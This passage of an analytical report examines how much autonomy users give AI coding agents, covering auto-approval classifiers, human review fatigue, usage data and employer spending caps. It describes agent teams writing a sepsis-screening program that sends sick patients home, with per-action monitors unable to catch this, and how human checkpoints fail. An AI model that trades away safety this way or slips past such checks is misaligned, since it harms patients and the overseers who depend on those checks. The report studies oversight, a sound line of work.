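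They propose dozens of remedies for developers and employers. Before the programmer sees Claude's plan, the tool could prompt her to write down which files she expects to change, so that the plan doesn't shape her view. At a risky step, it could prompt her to state the assumption her approval depends on. It could group related edits so that she makes one real decision instead of forty trivial ones. Her employer could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, stop rewarding sheer output and make sure the person who approves the work doesn't benefit from its approval. The employer could also plant known errors in the agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a rest or more training.

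Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers also planted an error. Mitchell and colleagues would treat a missed error as a reason to help the reviewer, while Anthropic treated it as a reason to replace the reviewer. The data give some support to both views. The share of dangerous commands that testers caught fell from 17% to 5% over a session, a decline that breaks and fewer prompts are meant to prevent. But even fresh testers missed five in six, so rest alone would leave people far behind the classifier, and a better checkpoint would have to change what people see and decide.

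Plans may be that kind of checkpoint, since users reject 39% of them, thirteen times the rate for single commands. But a user may reject a plan because she prefers another method, which doesn't show that she would notice a dangerous one. Anthropic doesn't report testing this, for example by planting a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many testers objected. Nor did it compare auto mode with any of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose. Their position paper has no experiment of its own, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation, so neither side has shown how a classifier compares with well-designed human review.

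The main reply to Mitchell and colleagues is that users were already bypassing the old checkpoints. A programmer who is annoyed enough by an extra permission prompt can bypass all the prompts, which leaves her with no protection. Anthropic reports that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards doing this. Mitchell and colleagues concede that people may dislike tools that make them less reliant on AI. A vendor that adds friction may therefore lose customers to one that doesn't.

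But this reply is a better argument for offering auto mode than for making it the default. Anthropic left fixed default settings alone and asked users with other preferences at most once whether they wanted to switch. Someone who had set Claude Code to bypass every check could keep that setting. The new default mainly affected people who had never changed the setting and were still getting prompts. For them, the change removed a human check, although Anthropic's evidence suggests it was a poor one.

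Approval can also be partly automated. Before auto mode existed, an engineer at Nuro built his own version, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person through the company's chat system. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend automating the checks that need no judgment and leaving the rest to people. Anthropic's classifier usually sends a blocked action back to Claude instead of to a person, which avoids a wait but means that people see fewer of the difficult cases. Some customers have restored human approval for certain actions. Garner Health's platform engineering manager, for example, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

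### Agents that check other agents

Vendors could also have agents review one another's work, which would keep a second opinion without making anyone wait. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this makes a team of agents behave as safely as a single agent. In one task, Claude had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

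In some runs, a single agent did the whole job, and in others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents that had no contact with one another. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models in the study, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most about 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the other models. A more capable model therefore doesn't reliably make a safer team, and testing one agent doesn't predict how a team will behave.

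The researchers then tried three kinds of review: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing one another, and review by the manager. They repeated all three with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. None of these reliably closed the gap. A group chat didn't either, though it helped somewhat with the two newest models on the sepsis task.

The likely cause was diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. Across models, the single agent scored 24 points higher on safety than the team, but only 4 points higher among runs that were alike in testing, discovery and attempted repairs. This explanation fitted the news task less well.

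When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole system and let it change any file, the team's score on the sepsis task rose by 26 points. A written safety specification from the manager raised the score by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. The combination also worked best on the news task, although with one model it closed only part of the gap. The study covers only Claude models and goals designed to conflict, and it uses a single agent's choice, not a person's, as the standard.

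Unlike the reviewers that failed, auto mode's classifier is outside the team and can block an action. But it checks actions one at a time. If a team wrote a sepsis program in the project folder, most of its actions would be ordinary edits, which Claude Code allows without running the classifier. Nothing in those edits would show that the finished program sends sick patients home. Someone has to run the whole program and look at the results. Unless the team has an agent with that job, the person who reviews the finished work has to do it.

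## How much autonomy do users actually give their agents?

A typical turn with a coding agent lasts about a minute or less, while roughly one in a thousand lasts 45 minutes or more. Most of the evidence comes from vendors, whose studies variously measure how long the agent works, how many agents a person runs at once, the estimated difficulty of the tasks, and how often somebody steps in. A user can give an agent a lot of autonomy by one measure and very little by another.

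### How long agents work before they stop

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) timed turns in interactive Claude Code sessions, from when Claude started work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests the fall may have occurred because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. New users could also have held the median down even if existing users were allowing longer turns.

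Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, studied Claude Code records from companies in spring 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports a median session of one minute and a 99.9th percentile of 94 minutes. These figures probably describe turns rather than sessions, because the paper's separate chart of turns shows similar lengths. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes, and one minute is the shortest turn it can record.

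*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions in public GitHub projects whose developers chose to log them. The table shows its figures for Claude Code beside those from the two companies.

| Source | Whose turns | Period | Median | 99.9th percentile |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Anthropic | All interactive Claude Code users | October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
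| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code users at companies | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | Developers who publish their session logs | January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

SWE-chat, a study by Stanford researchers who were not selling an agent, supports the vendors' basic account. However, the developers it studied are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

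The longest agent turns in Jellyfish's data include idle time. In a small sample that Jellyfish examined closely, one turn lasted more than three hours because the agent was waiting for automated tests. Another agent was checking a scheduled job every ten minutes and producing nothing. The agents had plenty of autonomy during those hours, since nobody stepped in, but they did little work.

Repeated failures can also lengthen a run, turning a task of twenty operations into one of eighty (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026). The length of a run doesn't show how much damage the agent did. In the paper's main example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the conversation.

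Faster models shorten turns without reducing autonomy. Anthropic offers a fast mode that writes 2.5 times as quickly, so text that took 45 minutes to write would take 18. Subagents working in parallel also shorten turns.

The median turn length is a poor guide to where agents spend their time, because it counts a long turn the same as a short one. In Jellyfish's data, the 95th percentile was 8 minutes and the 99th was 27. In every 100 turns, the longest five therefore take at least 59 minutes together, while the shortest fifty take 50. Long turns are rare, but they make up a good part of the work that a vendor has to supply or can sell.

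Jellyfish attributes longer agent runs to a new model, Opus 4.7. The model's 99.9th-percentile run length rose above 150 minutes soon after release, then settled near 90. Opus 4.6 had stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes, so the lasting change was small. The early rise may have come from people trying out the new model.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

In Anthropic's February data, people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the work, interrupting when something goes wrong.

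But the comparison may partly reflect which users became experienced. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so reaching 750 sessions required an average of about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted more autonomy from the beginning. They may also interrupt more because they attempt harder work, or because those who have turned off permission prompts can no longer stop an action by denying permission.

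Newer auto-approve figures would be weaker evidence of how much autonomy users choose to give. When Anthropic collected these data, Claude Code asked for approval by default, so a session without prompts reflected a user's choice. Auto mode has since become the default, so a user may now have a session without prompts only because they left the settings alone.

Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns, which is close to Anthropic's figure for newcomers. Users objected much more often after a turn was over. In about 46% of prompts, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. The exact share is uncertain because an AI model classified the prompts, and its labels matched those of human judges only 79% of the time on whether a prompt was an objection. The rates barely changed between January and September, which included the first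 weeks of auto mode as the default.

People also objected about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. Sessions in which it wrote more than 99% of the committed lines rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. These sessions cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when person and agent both contributed, and introduced about three times as many detected security flaws per line. Autonomy may not have caused either difference, because the two kinds of session may involve different work and a single rule about software versions accounts for a third of the flaws.

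Anthropic reported that Claude asks for clarification more often than people interrupt it, but Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with questions in only about 3% of turns. The two studies may count questions differently. SWE-chat does support Anthropic's finding that users pay attention to plans. Presenting a plan made up 0.1% of the agents' tool calls, yet it was the last call in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted.

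Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measured who made the decisions in about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions. According to a classifier, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but 20% of those about how to do it. Claude took about 8 actions per turn when the user controlled the execution, and about 16 when Claude did most of the planning too.

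Users with more expertise in the task also got more work from each prompt, about 12 actions compared with five for novices. Some long turns therefore come from people who know exactly what they want. In the billing repair, a programmer who specified the date format, the affected files and the tests could leave Claude alone for longer than a colleague who asked it to "fix the invoices", while delegating fewer decisions.

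These session studies leave out some of the most autonomous work. The expertise study excludes non-interactive runs, such as when a script starts Claude Code, and Anthropic says these runs are "a substantial share of activity". OpenAI also excludes them from its running-time figures. Jellyfish's records do not directly identify them, so its longest turns may include some.

Anthropic's data on its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude, come closer to covering this work. Anthropic had Claude examine 998,481 tool calls. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. When staff checked the classifications, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved but sometimes reported involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. At least about 27% of the calls had no visible human involvement,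 though someone may have reviewed the results later. The sample counts calls, not agents, so an agent that makes 500 calls weighs as much as 500 agents that make one each.

Jellyfish reports low supervision in 83% of the longest turns but only 9% of turns below the 90th percentile in length. "Low" means that a person was active for at most 30% of the turn. Part of the difference comes from measuring supervision as a share of the turn's length. By this measure, 28 minutes of activity in a 94-minute turn counts as low supervision, while 20 seconds in a one-minute turn does not.

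Developers seem to want fewer interruptions but firm limits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports what developers said would make them give coding agents more autonomy. Two thirds of the answers mentioned reliable work, and 59% mentioned actions that are limited, visible or reversible. One developer wanted to decide what an agent could change or delete "without having to supervise every action".

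### How many agents people run, and on what

OpenAI measured how many agents Codex users ran at once during the week before June 11, 2026. Johnston and colleagues report that 67.4% of users with organizational accounts and 63.9% of those with individual accounts never ran two simultaneously. Among OpenAI's own staff who used Codex, only 10.7% never did, and 28.6% ran five or more simultaneously at some point.

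These figures describe each person's busiest moment of the week. Two turns in separate conversations count as concurrent if they overlap for more than 30 seconds, so someone who briefly ran five agents once is grouped with someone who ran five all week. The measure also presumably misses subagents within a single conversation. In SWE-chat, Claude started at least one subagent in 48% of Claude Code sessions. A person can therefore be delegating deeply even when she thinks she is using one agent.

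The figures also cover only Codex users. Over 28 days, fewer than 1% of OpenAI's active individual users used Codex, compared with 17.3% of organizational users. Even in Codex, about 40% of turns used no external tool and may have been ordinary conversation.

On June 11, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex that day had agents running for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, recent use was about 71 hours a day, or three agents working around the clock, up nearly 88% from April 7. The heaviest users outside OpenAI ran their agents for much less time, but their daily total also grew over the period, by roughly 25% for organizational users and 50% for individuals. OpenAI counts pauses of up to 30 minutes, such as a slow test or a short wait for the user, as running time.

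Customers also handed over larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual users made at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. By May 2026, 25.6% did. The estimates come from GPT-5 mini, a small model that read conversations from a random 0.1% of individual accounts that allowed OpenAI to train on their data.

To test these estimates, OpenAI applied the same method to 1,000 competitive programming problems. The model's estimated times correlated at 0.65 with the times of the fastest human solvers. This shows that the model can roughly rank contest problems, but not that it can tell a six-hour office task from a ten-hour one. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) therefore calls the thresholds "directional rather than exact".

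The share of people who make at least one large request also grows when they use Codex more often. If each of *n* requests has the same probability *p* of being that large, the share is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. People would have had to send about 14 times as many requests for more frequent use alone to raise the share from 2.1% to 25.6%. Some users may have done so, but this is unlikely to explain the whole rise. The mix of users also changed, because the number of weekly users grew more than fivefold between January and June. A request for a day's work does not show that the agent finished the work or that nobody intervened.

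### Is OpenAI's staff a preview of other workplaces?

OpenAI's summary of the research says the company believes the staff's habits "will be the future of work". Johnston and colleagues are more cautious. They say the staff are not representative, since they have no usage limits, know the models well, share their methods and often work on the systems themselves. But they too suggest that the staff show what use may look like once obstacles such as usage limits and unfamiliarity with the models disappear.

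OpenAI's own adoption history gives this view some support. In the second half of 2025, its staff divided their work between ChatGPT and Codex much as outside organizations did in June 2026. Engineers moved to Codex first. In legal and recruiting, Codex's share of output was close to zero in January, about 20% in early April and roughly 75% a month later. If staff had used Codex only out of loyalty to their employer, the lawyers would probably have adopted it sooner. However, the company was also running training sessions and encouraging every department to use Codex, so the speed of the change does not show what would happen without that push.

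Free use alone does not seem to be enough to make people delegate more. Through August 2025, the average OpenAI worker produced less than 10% of their tokens with Codex, although staff presumably already had generous access to it. Customers on flat-rate plans pay nothing extra for a second agent until they reach their limits, yet most individual users never ran one. Some may have been saving their allowance, but many probably had no second task ready or didn't want to check the results.

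OpenAI's employees also have reasons to run agents that most workers lack. They can find faults in the product by using it heavily, and their employer benefits when it can show that everyone uses agents. Researchers' token output grew the most, and its median in June was 56 times the November level. The token count measures how much computing the staff used, but not whether the work was worth what it cost.

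At the hypothetical rate of $5 an hour used earlier, the median employee's 2.5 hours would cost $12.50 a day, and the heaviest users' 71 hours would cost $355. Many employers would pay $12.50 to save an office worker half an hour. Spending $355 would need a much stronger justification, which users have no reason to look for if they aren't paying. The median is therefore the more plausible guide to demand elsewhere, while the heaviest users show how much people may use agents when someone else pays.

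### Evidence outside software

Nearly half the tool calls in Anthropic's API data were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Claude scored the calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and risk. Automated checks that a system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy but 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible. In this sample, then, people mostly gave agents freedom where mistakes would do little harm, although some of the riskiest calls probably came from tests.

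The best evidence on general office work comes from Perplexity, an AI search company. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) compares Perplexity's agent, Computer, with its ordinary Search product in 10,000 cases where the same person sent both nearly identical first requests. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session, and Search for 33 seconds. Because the users and their requests were matched, the difference comes from the products rather than from harder tasks.

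The study also reports that Computer reduced completion time from 269 minutes to 36. The researchers estimated the 269 minutes from how long a person would need for each action the agent took. The 36 minutes match the 26 minutes of machine work plus ten minutes that the researchers assumed for human oversight. Perplexity recorded the agent's working time, but the saving is calculated partly from these estimates.

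Yang's article on the study, also called *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, reports that Computer paused for the user in 38% of sessions. It asked for approval in 24.2% of sessions and asked an open question in 16.9%. Users stopped it in only 3.7% of sessions, about as often as they stopped Search. Yang takes this as a sign of trust, though users may also have been busy with something else. By comparison, if Claude Code users interrupt 5% of turns at random and a session has four turns, about 19% of sessions contain an interruption. Programmers seem either to watch their agents more closely or to have more reason to redirect them.

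The data cover the first three months after Computer's launch, when most users were enthusiasts. The study relies on one vendor's records, which don't cover what users did with the results elsewhere.

How much autonomy people give an agent also depends on the product's design. An earlier Perplexity study, which Johnston and colleagues summarize, found that people used the company's browser agent, Comet, for work, learning, shopping and travel. Staufer and colleagues rate Comet among the most autonomous agents in their index because it carries on by itself once started, while ChatGPT Agent asks before sensitive operations. Someone who gives both the same shopping task therefore gives Comet more autonomy without having chosen to.

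*How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that existing research focuses on platforms based in the United States, and that little of it covers how people use Chinese ones.

### Could agents handle more than people give them?

Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than users allow them, and calls this gap a "deployment overhang". If this is right, vendors could sell much longer runs without waiting for better models.

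Part of the argument rests on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software, and records how long human experts need for them. It then fits a curve to the agent's results:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent succeeds half the time. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reports that the best horizons passed ten hours in 2026, after doubling about every four months since 2023 on METR's revised tasks. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long.

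Anthropic compared METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours, with the 42 minutes that Claude Code's 99.9th-percentile turn lasted at the time. It acknowledged that the two are not directly comparable but still concluded that people give models less latitude than the models could handle. But METR's five hours measure how long a human would take to do the work, while the 42 minutes measure how long the agent worked. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns that the horizon "is not the time an agent can work unattended". Jellyfish confuses the two when it predicts from METR's trend that agents will run for four hours on a single task by the end of 2026.

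The difference in units can matter a lot. In Perplexity's figures, 26 minutes of agent work replaced an estimated 269 minutes of mostly human work, a ratio of about ten to one. At that ratio, a 42-minute programming turn would do about seven hours of human work, more than Opus 4.5's horizon. The ratio for Claude Code could be very different, but unless we know it, the comparison cannot show an overhang.

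Anthropic's records from its own staff are more relevant. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. The drop in interventions is consistent with staff having been too cautious before, but also with the simpler explanation that better models needed fewer corrections.

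A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to leave an agent unsupervised. If *β* is 1, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on tasks that take a person five hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take an hour and a quarter. METR's published 80% horizons are also several times shorter than its 50% horizons. A programmer who gives Claude small pieces of work and checks each one may be responding sensibly to those odds.

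How long a task takes a person is not always a good measure of how hard it is for an agent either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical review of METR's method, suggests that another measure may be better for future tests. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on ordinary computer work, found that 44.4% of the tasks people could do in under half an hour were hard for agents, often because they required precise timing or close attention to the screen. Outside software development, even a short task may therefore be unsuitable for an agent.

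## Do customers push back, and over what?

Customers object to the price of agents, to losing control over them and to poor results. Objections to price have had the most visible effect. During 2026 several large employers stopped rewarding heavy use of AI and began to cap it, although total spending was still rising in October. Worries about control and results have mostly led companies to check agents' output and guard their live systems, which still lets agents work alone between checks.

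### When employers rewarded heavy use

Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI every week, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*, and an internal leaderboard ranked employees by how much they used it. The company told employees the ranking would not count in performance reviews. Fortune (2026) reported in May that several still worried that managers watched it.

A Meta employee built a leaderboard called Claudeonomics that tracked the token use of more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) reports that staff used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and that some kept agents working for hours to raise their totals. At the $5 per million tokens that Munis assumes for one heavy user, 60 trillion tokens would cost $300 million. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*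 estimates Meta's bill at $900 million at Anthropic's public prices, or perhaps $100 million or more after discounts.

In a vendor's records, a run started to climb a leaderboard looks like demand for autonomy. The reports don't show how common such runs were, but they are a reason to be careful with usage figures from the first half of 2026, especially those for the heaviest users.

Extra tokens also did little to improve results in the simulation by Xu and colleagues, both on software repairs and on school mathematics problems. On the mathematics problems, employees told to keep the agent working used 2,400 tokens instead of 1,300 and got slightly fewer answers right, 89.8% against 92.2%. The employees were simulated and followed instructions, so the experiment tests what the extra work achieves, but not how real people respond to a leaderboard.

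Both leaderboards were gone by mid-June. The employee who built Meta's took it down two days after the press revealed it. In a notice, the employee blamed the sharing of its data outside the company, and Meta said it had not asked for the removal. Amazon said its leaderboard had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Employees who spoke to 404 Media suspected that Amazon had really removed it because of cheating and waste, and one admitted to cheating after managers complained that they weren't using AI enough. Amazon still wants developers to use AI, but instead of ranking them by tokens, it now measures how regularly they use it for meaningful code, according to heise.

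### Employers set limits

Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rising spending on Claude with anything customers valued, according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026). By June, Uber had capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month. An Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg that the cap applies to each tool separately, though some reports describe it as a limit on an employee's total AI spending. It covers only agentic coding software, such as Cursor and Claude Code, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). The programmer and blogger Simon Willison calculated that an engineer with two such tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11% of the median pay package for Uber's engineers in the United States.

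Other companies were doing the same. The Economist reported in mid-June that businesses were struggling to control their AI costs. *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (Landymore, 2026) quotes an unnamed technology executive from that report, who expected "an absolute nightmare" as companies tried to reconcile the bills with their enthusiasm. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AT&T had started to limit some employees' access to GitHub Copilot, which had moved to metered billing about two weeks earlier, and that Meta was curbing its staff's spending.

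*Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Apple also cut some engineers' daily AI budgets in October and was considering deeper cuts while it expanded its use of AI. *Our AI agent experience* (Cohen, 2026) describes how the consultancy Accenture began on October 1 to pay for only a small amount of Claude use per person from its central budget. Accenture denies that it has put a firm limit on access, since staff can charge further use to a project. The table converts these amounts into agent hours at the invented price of $5 an hour used earlier.

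| Company | Amount per person | What it covers | Agent hours at $5 an hour |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Uber | $1,500 a month | Each agentic coding tool | 300 a month per tool |
| Apple | $200 a day, down from $300 | AI use by some engineers | 40 a day |
| Accenture | $29 a month | Claude; projects pay for anything more | About 6 a month |

At this price, an Uber programmer could run one agent for ten hours a day all month without reaching the cap, but two agents running around the clock would reach it in just over six days. A cap of this size therefore restricts parallel and overnight work much more than ordinary supervised use. Accenture's allowance is so small that it would affect almost anyone who uses an agent regularly.

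Spending caps limit how much agents work, but they don't require anyone to watch them. Permission prompts save tokens only when they stop a wasteful action. A limited budget gives an employee a reason to check the plan before an expensive run, because a failed run uses up money she could have spent on another.

### The case against rationing

Cohen's article, written with Joe Mohen, argues that companies should compare what a finished piece of work costs with and without AI, instead of asking how many tokens each employee should get. They say a company that overspends can recover in the next quarter, but one that is left behind can't. Their main example is a website that an agency quoted at $60,000. Three employees who had never built a website made it with AI agents in three days, using a few hundred dollars of tokens.

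That comparison should also include the employees' time. Nine working days at, say, $1,000 a day would bring the cost to a little over $9,000, still far below the quote. But Uber's cap would have allowed the whole project. Accenture's allowance would not, though its staff could have charged the tokens to a project budget, where somebody can weigh the cost against the value of the website. The example is a good argument against very small caps without exceptions, but it is not much evidence for or against a cap of $1,500, which affects only spending above that amount.

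The claim about recovery doesn't settle the question either, because a company can also raise a cap in the next quarter. Rationing does lasting damage only if a few months of it put the company permanently behind, and the article gives no case of this. Both writers run companies in the field, Mohen as chairman of a robotics firm and Cohen as chief executive of AI Economics, and they chose their own successes as examples.

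Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, made a similar but stronger argument. According to Munis, he claimed that his best engineer spends the equivalent of their own salary on tokens and is five to ten times more productive, so there should be "no limit". If tokens double what an engineer costs, the company breaks even when the engineer's output doubles. But Meta's best engineer is a poor guide to its average one, and within a few months the company was reportedly limiting its staff's spending.

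Tight limits also create work for people. Cohen cites an Accenture paper that reports hundreds of requests a day to lift individual spending limits in some of the company's environments. Each request is a kind of human checkpoint, but the person who answers it has to decide whether the work is worth the money and may never consider whether the agent is doing anything dangerous.

### Total spending kept rising

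*Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that token costs halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number of tokens used grew by 450%. If both figures are right, spending rose to 2.75 times its earlier level. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after Jevons's observation in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper tokens make more jobs worth giving to an agent, although better models would have increased use even at constant prices.

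Ramp, a corporate card and spending management company, publishes the most detailed figures on AI spending for 2026. The figures cover its own customers, and Ramp also sells software for controlling token spending, so it gains when companies worry about their AI bills. In June, the top 1% of these firms spent $7,500 per employee per month, while the median firm spent $11.38 (Dina, 2026, *The most AI-obsessed companies spend $7,500 per employee per month*). Fortune (2026) reported in September that the top 1% provide about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. Vendors could therefore lose much more revenue from cuts by a few heavy users than from caution elsewhere.

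For a while, those cuts seemed to have begun. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reported that spending per employee in the top 1% fell 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205. Ramp warned that many engineers take holidays in August and that estimates for such a small group are volatile. It had just revised its July figure up from about $7,400 to $7,976.

*New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that total AI spending recovered in October to a new peak, 1.65% above September. The top 1% of firms spent $10,200 per employee, up 9% in a month, so their September figure must have been about $9,400. That is 30% above the August figure Ramp first published, which suggests either an unusually large rise in September or another large revision. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee. As Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026) points out, most of the companies complaining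 about cost are early adopters, and a firm that spends $16 per employee has little to cut.

Growth has nevertheless slowed by the standards of 2025, and customers are paying less for each token. The average price in Ramp's data fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in September, and by another 21% in the month before Kharazian's November report. If that last fall applied to all the spending he counts, businesses bought about 29% more tokens in October for 1.65% more money. Part of the saving comes from price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and part from customers switching to cheaper models, which some companies told Ramp they now make the default for their staff. Customers have pushed back on what they pay for agents' work, but the amount of that work keeps growing.

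Falling token prices also loosen any cap set in dollars. At Ramp's average prices, $300 bought 261 million tokens in March, while $200 bought 294 million in September. At those prices, Apple could have cut its engineers' budgets by a third and still left them with more tokens than the old budget bought in March. Apple may pay different prices. A company that wants to limit how much its agents do would have to keep lowering its cap as prices fall.

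In October, engineering teams still accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, though they spent less than at their summer peak. Much of the new growth came from customer service, whose share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3%. Kharazian suspects customer-service chatbots are the reason.

### Do agents work at weekends?

In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, Kharazian (2026) concludes from Ramp's data that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. He reasons that agents working around the clock would use as many tokens on Sundays as on any other day. But Sunday's share of weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as Sunday's share of card payments (6.5%).

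If use were spread evenly over the week, 14.3% of tokens would be used on Sundays. Even if no person used AI on Sundays, agents running evenly all week could account for at most 44% of tokens in the third quarter, down from 69% in late 2025. If employees use AI on the same days as they make payments, these agents' share is close to zero.

This is good evidence against large numbers of agents running continuously, but weak evidence about whether people supervise them. An agent that works alone from Tuesday evening to Wednesday morning adds only to the weekday totals. One reader replied to Kharazian that customers send most of their questions on weekdays, so an agent that answered them all without human help would also use most of its tokens on weekdays. To measure supervision, Ramp would need to know who started each run and who acted on the result.

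### Control over outputs, less over actions

When companies choose the software that runs their agents, control seems to matter more than cost. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026), published in August, reports a VentureBeat survey of 107 enterprises. When asked about their main concern with these platforms, 37% named limits in security and permissions, 23% dependence on one vendor, and 22% poor visibility into what agents do. Only 4% put total cost first when choosing a platform. 31% were putting most of their money into monitoring and debugging and 30% into enforcing security and permissions, whereas tools for building workflows had led a month earlier.

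These customers have reacted by buying more controls and spreading their work among vendors. The median enterprise used three platforms, and 85% used at least two. They rated their current platforms 4.17 out of 5, so they were not turning away from agents. Some of their concern was about the future, since about 85% said that half or fewer of their systems were truly multi-step. Most of the rest were basic assistants.

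VentureBeat's sample is small, so the 37% would have a margin of error of about nine points even if respondents had been chosen at random. People who answer a technology publication's poll are also unlikely to be typical. Complaints about permissions can mean different things, too. One company may want a person to approve each payment, while another may want a rule that blocks large payments so that nobody has to approve each one.

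KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, asks executives more directly about human approval. In the first quarter of 2026, 63% said they required people to validate agents' output, up from 22% a year earlier (KPMG, 2026). That rise is too large to be chance, even if each sample had only 130 executives, as KPMG's late-2025 survey did. In that survey, 60% restricted agents' access to sensitive data without human oversight, and nearly half kept a person involved in high-risk workflows. Cybersecurity Dive reports another set of KPMG results, in which 43% had identified high-risk uses where agents may not act autonomously.

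In KPMG's second-quarter survey (2026), however, the most popular approach for the next 6 to 12 months, chosen by 52% of executives, was to have a person validate the outputs without overseeing each action or decision. This is the checkpoint that makers of coding agents have kept, so most of these executives are not resisting the move toward more autonomous agents.

Employees may not do what executives require on paper, and a reviewer can approve an agent's outputs as carelessly as its commands. KPMG also advises companies on managing AI risks. A count of employers that switch off auto mode would be stronger evidence than any of these surveys. There are hints that some companies are stricter in practice. According to another reader of Kharazian's article, AT&T has nearly 500 agentic workflows, all of which started under human oversight and gain autonomy only once their accuracy reaches the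 mid-to-high 90s. If so, AT&T treats human checkpoints as a temporary measure.

### Poor results and accidents

Teams limit what they delegate to agents because they expect errors, even before any accident happens. In late 2025, *Measuring Agents in Production* found that 68% of the teams it surveyed let their agents take fewer than ten steps before a person intervened. The teams' top priority was most often making the agents work reliably. Technical performance came first for 38% of them, compliance for 17% and governance for 3%. Some teams let agents write bug reports for an engineer to act on, but not change the live system. Others required human approval at critical steps. These findings are stronger evidence of restraint than the executive surveys because they describe how working systems are built, though many of those systems ran on models that are now a year old.

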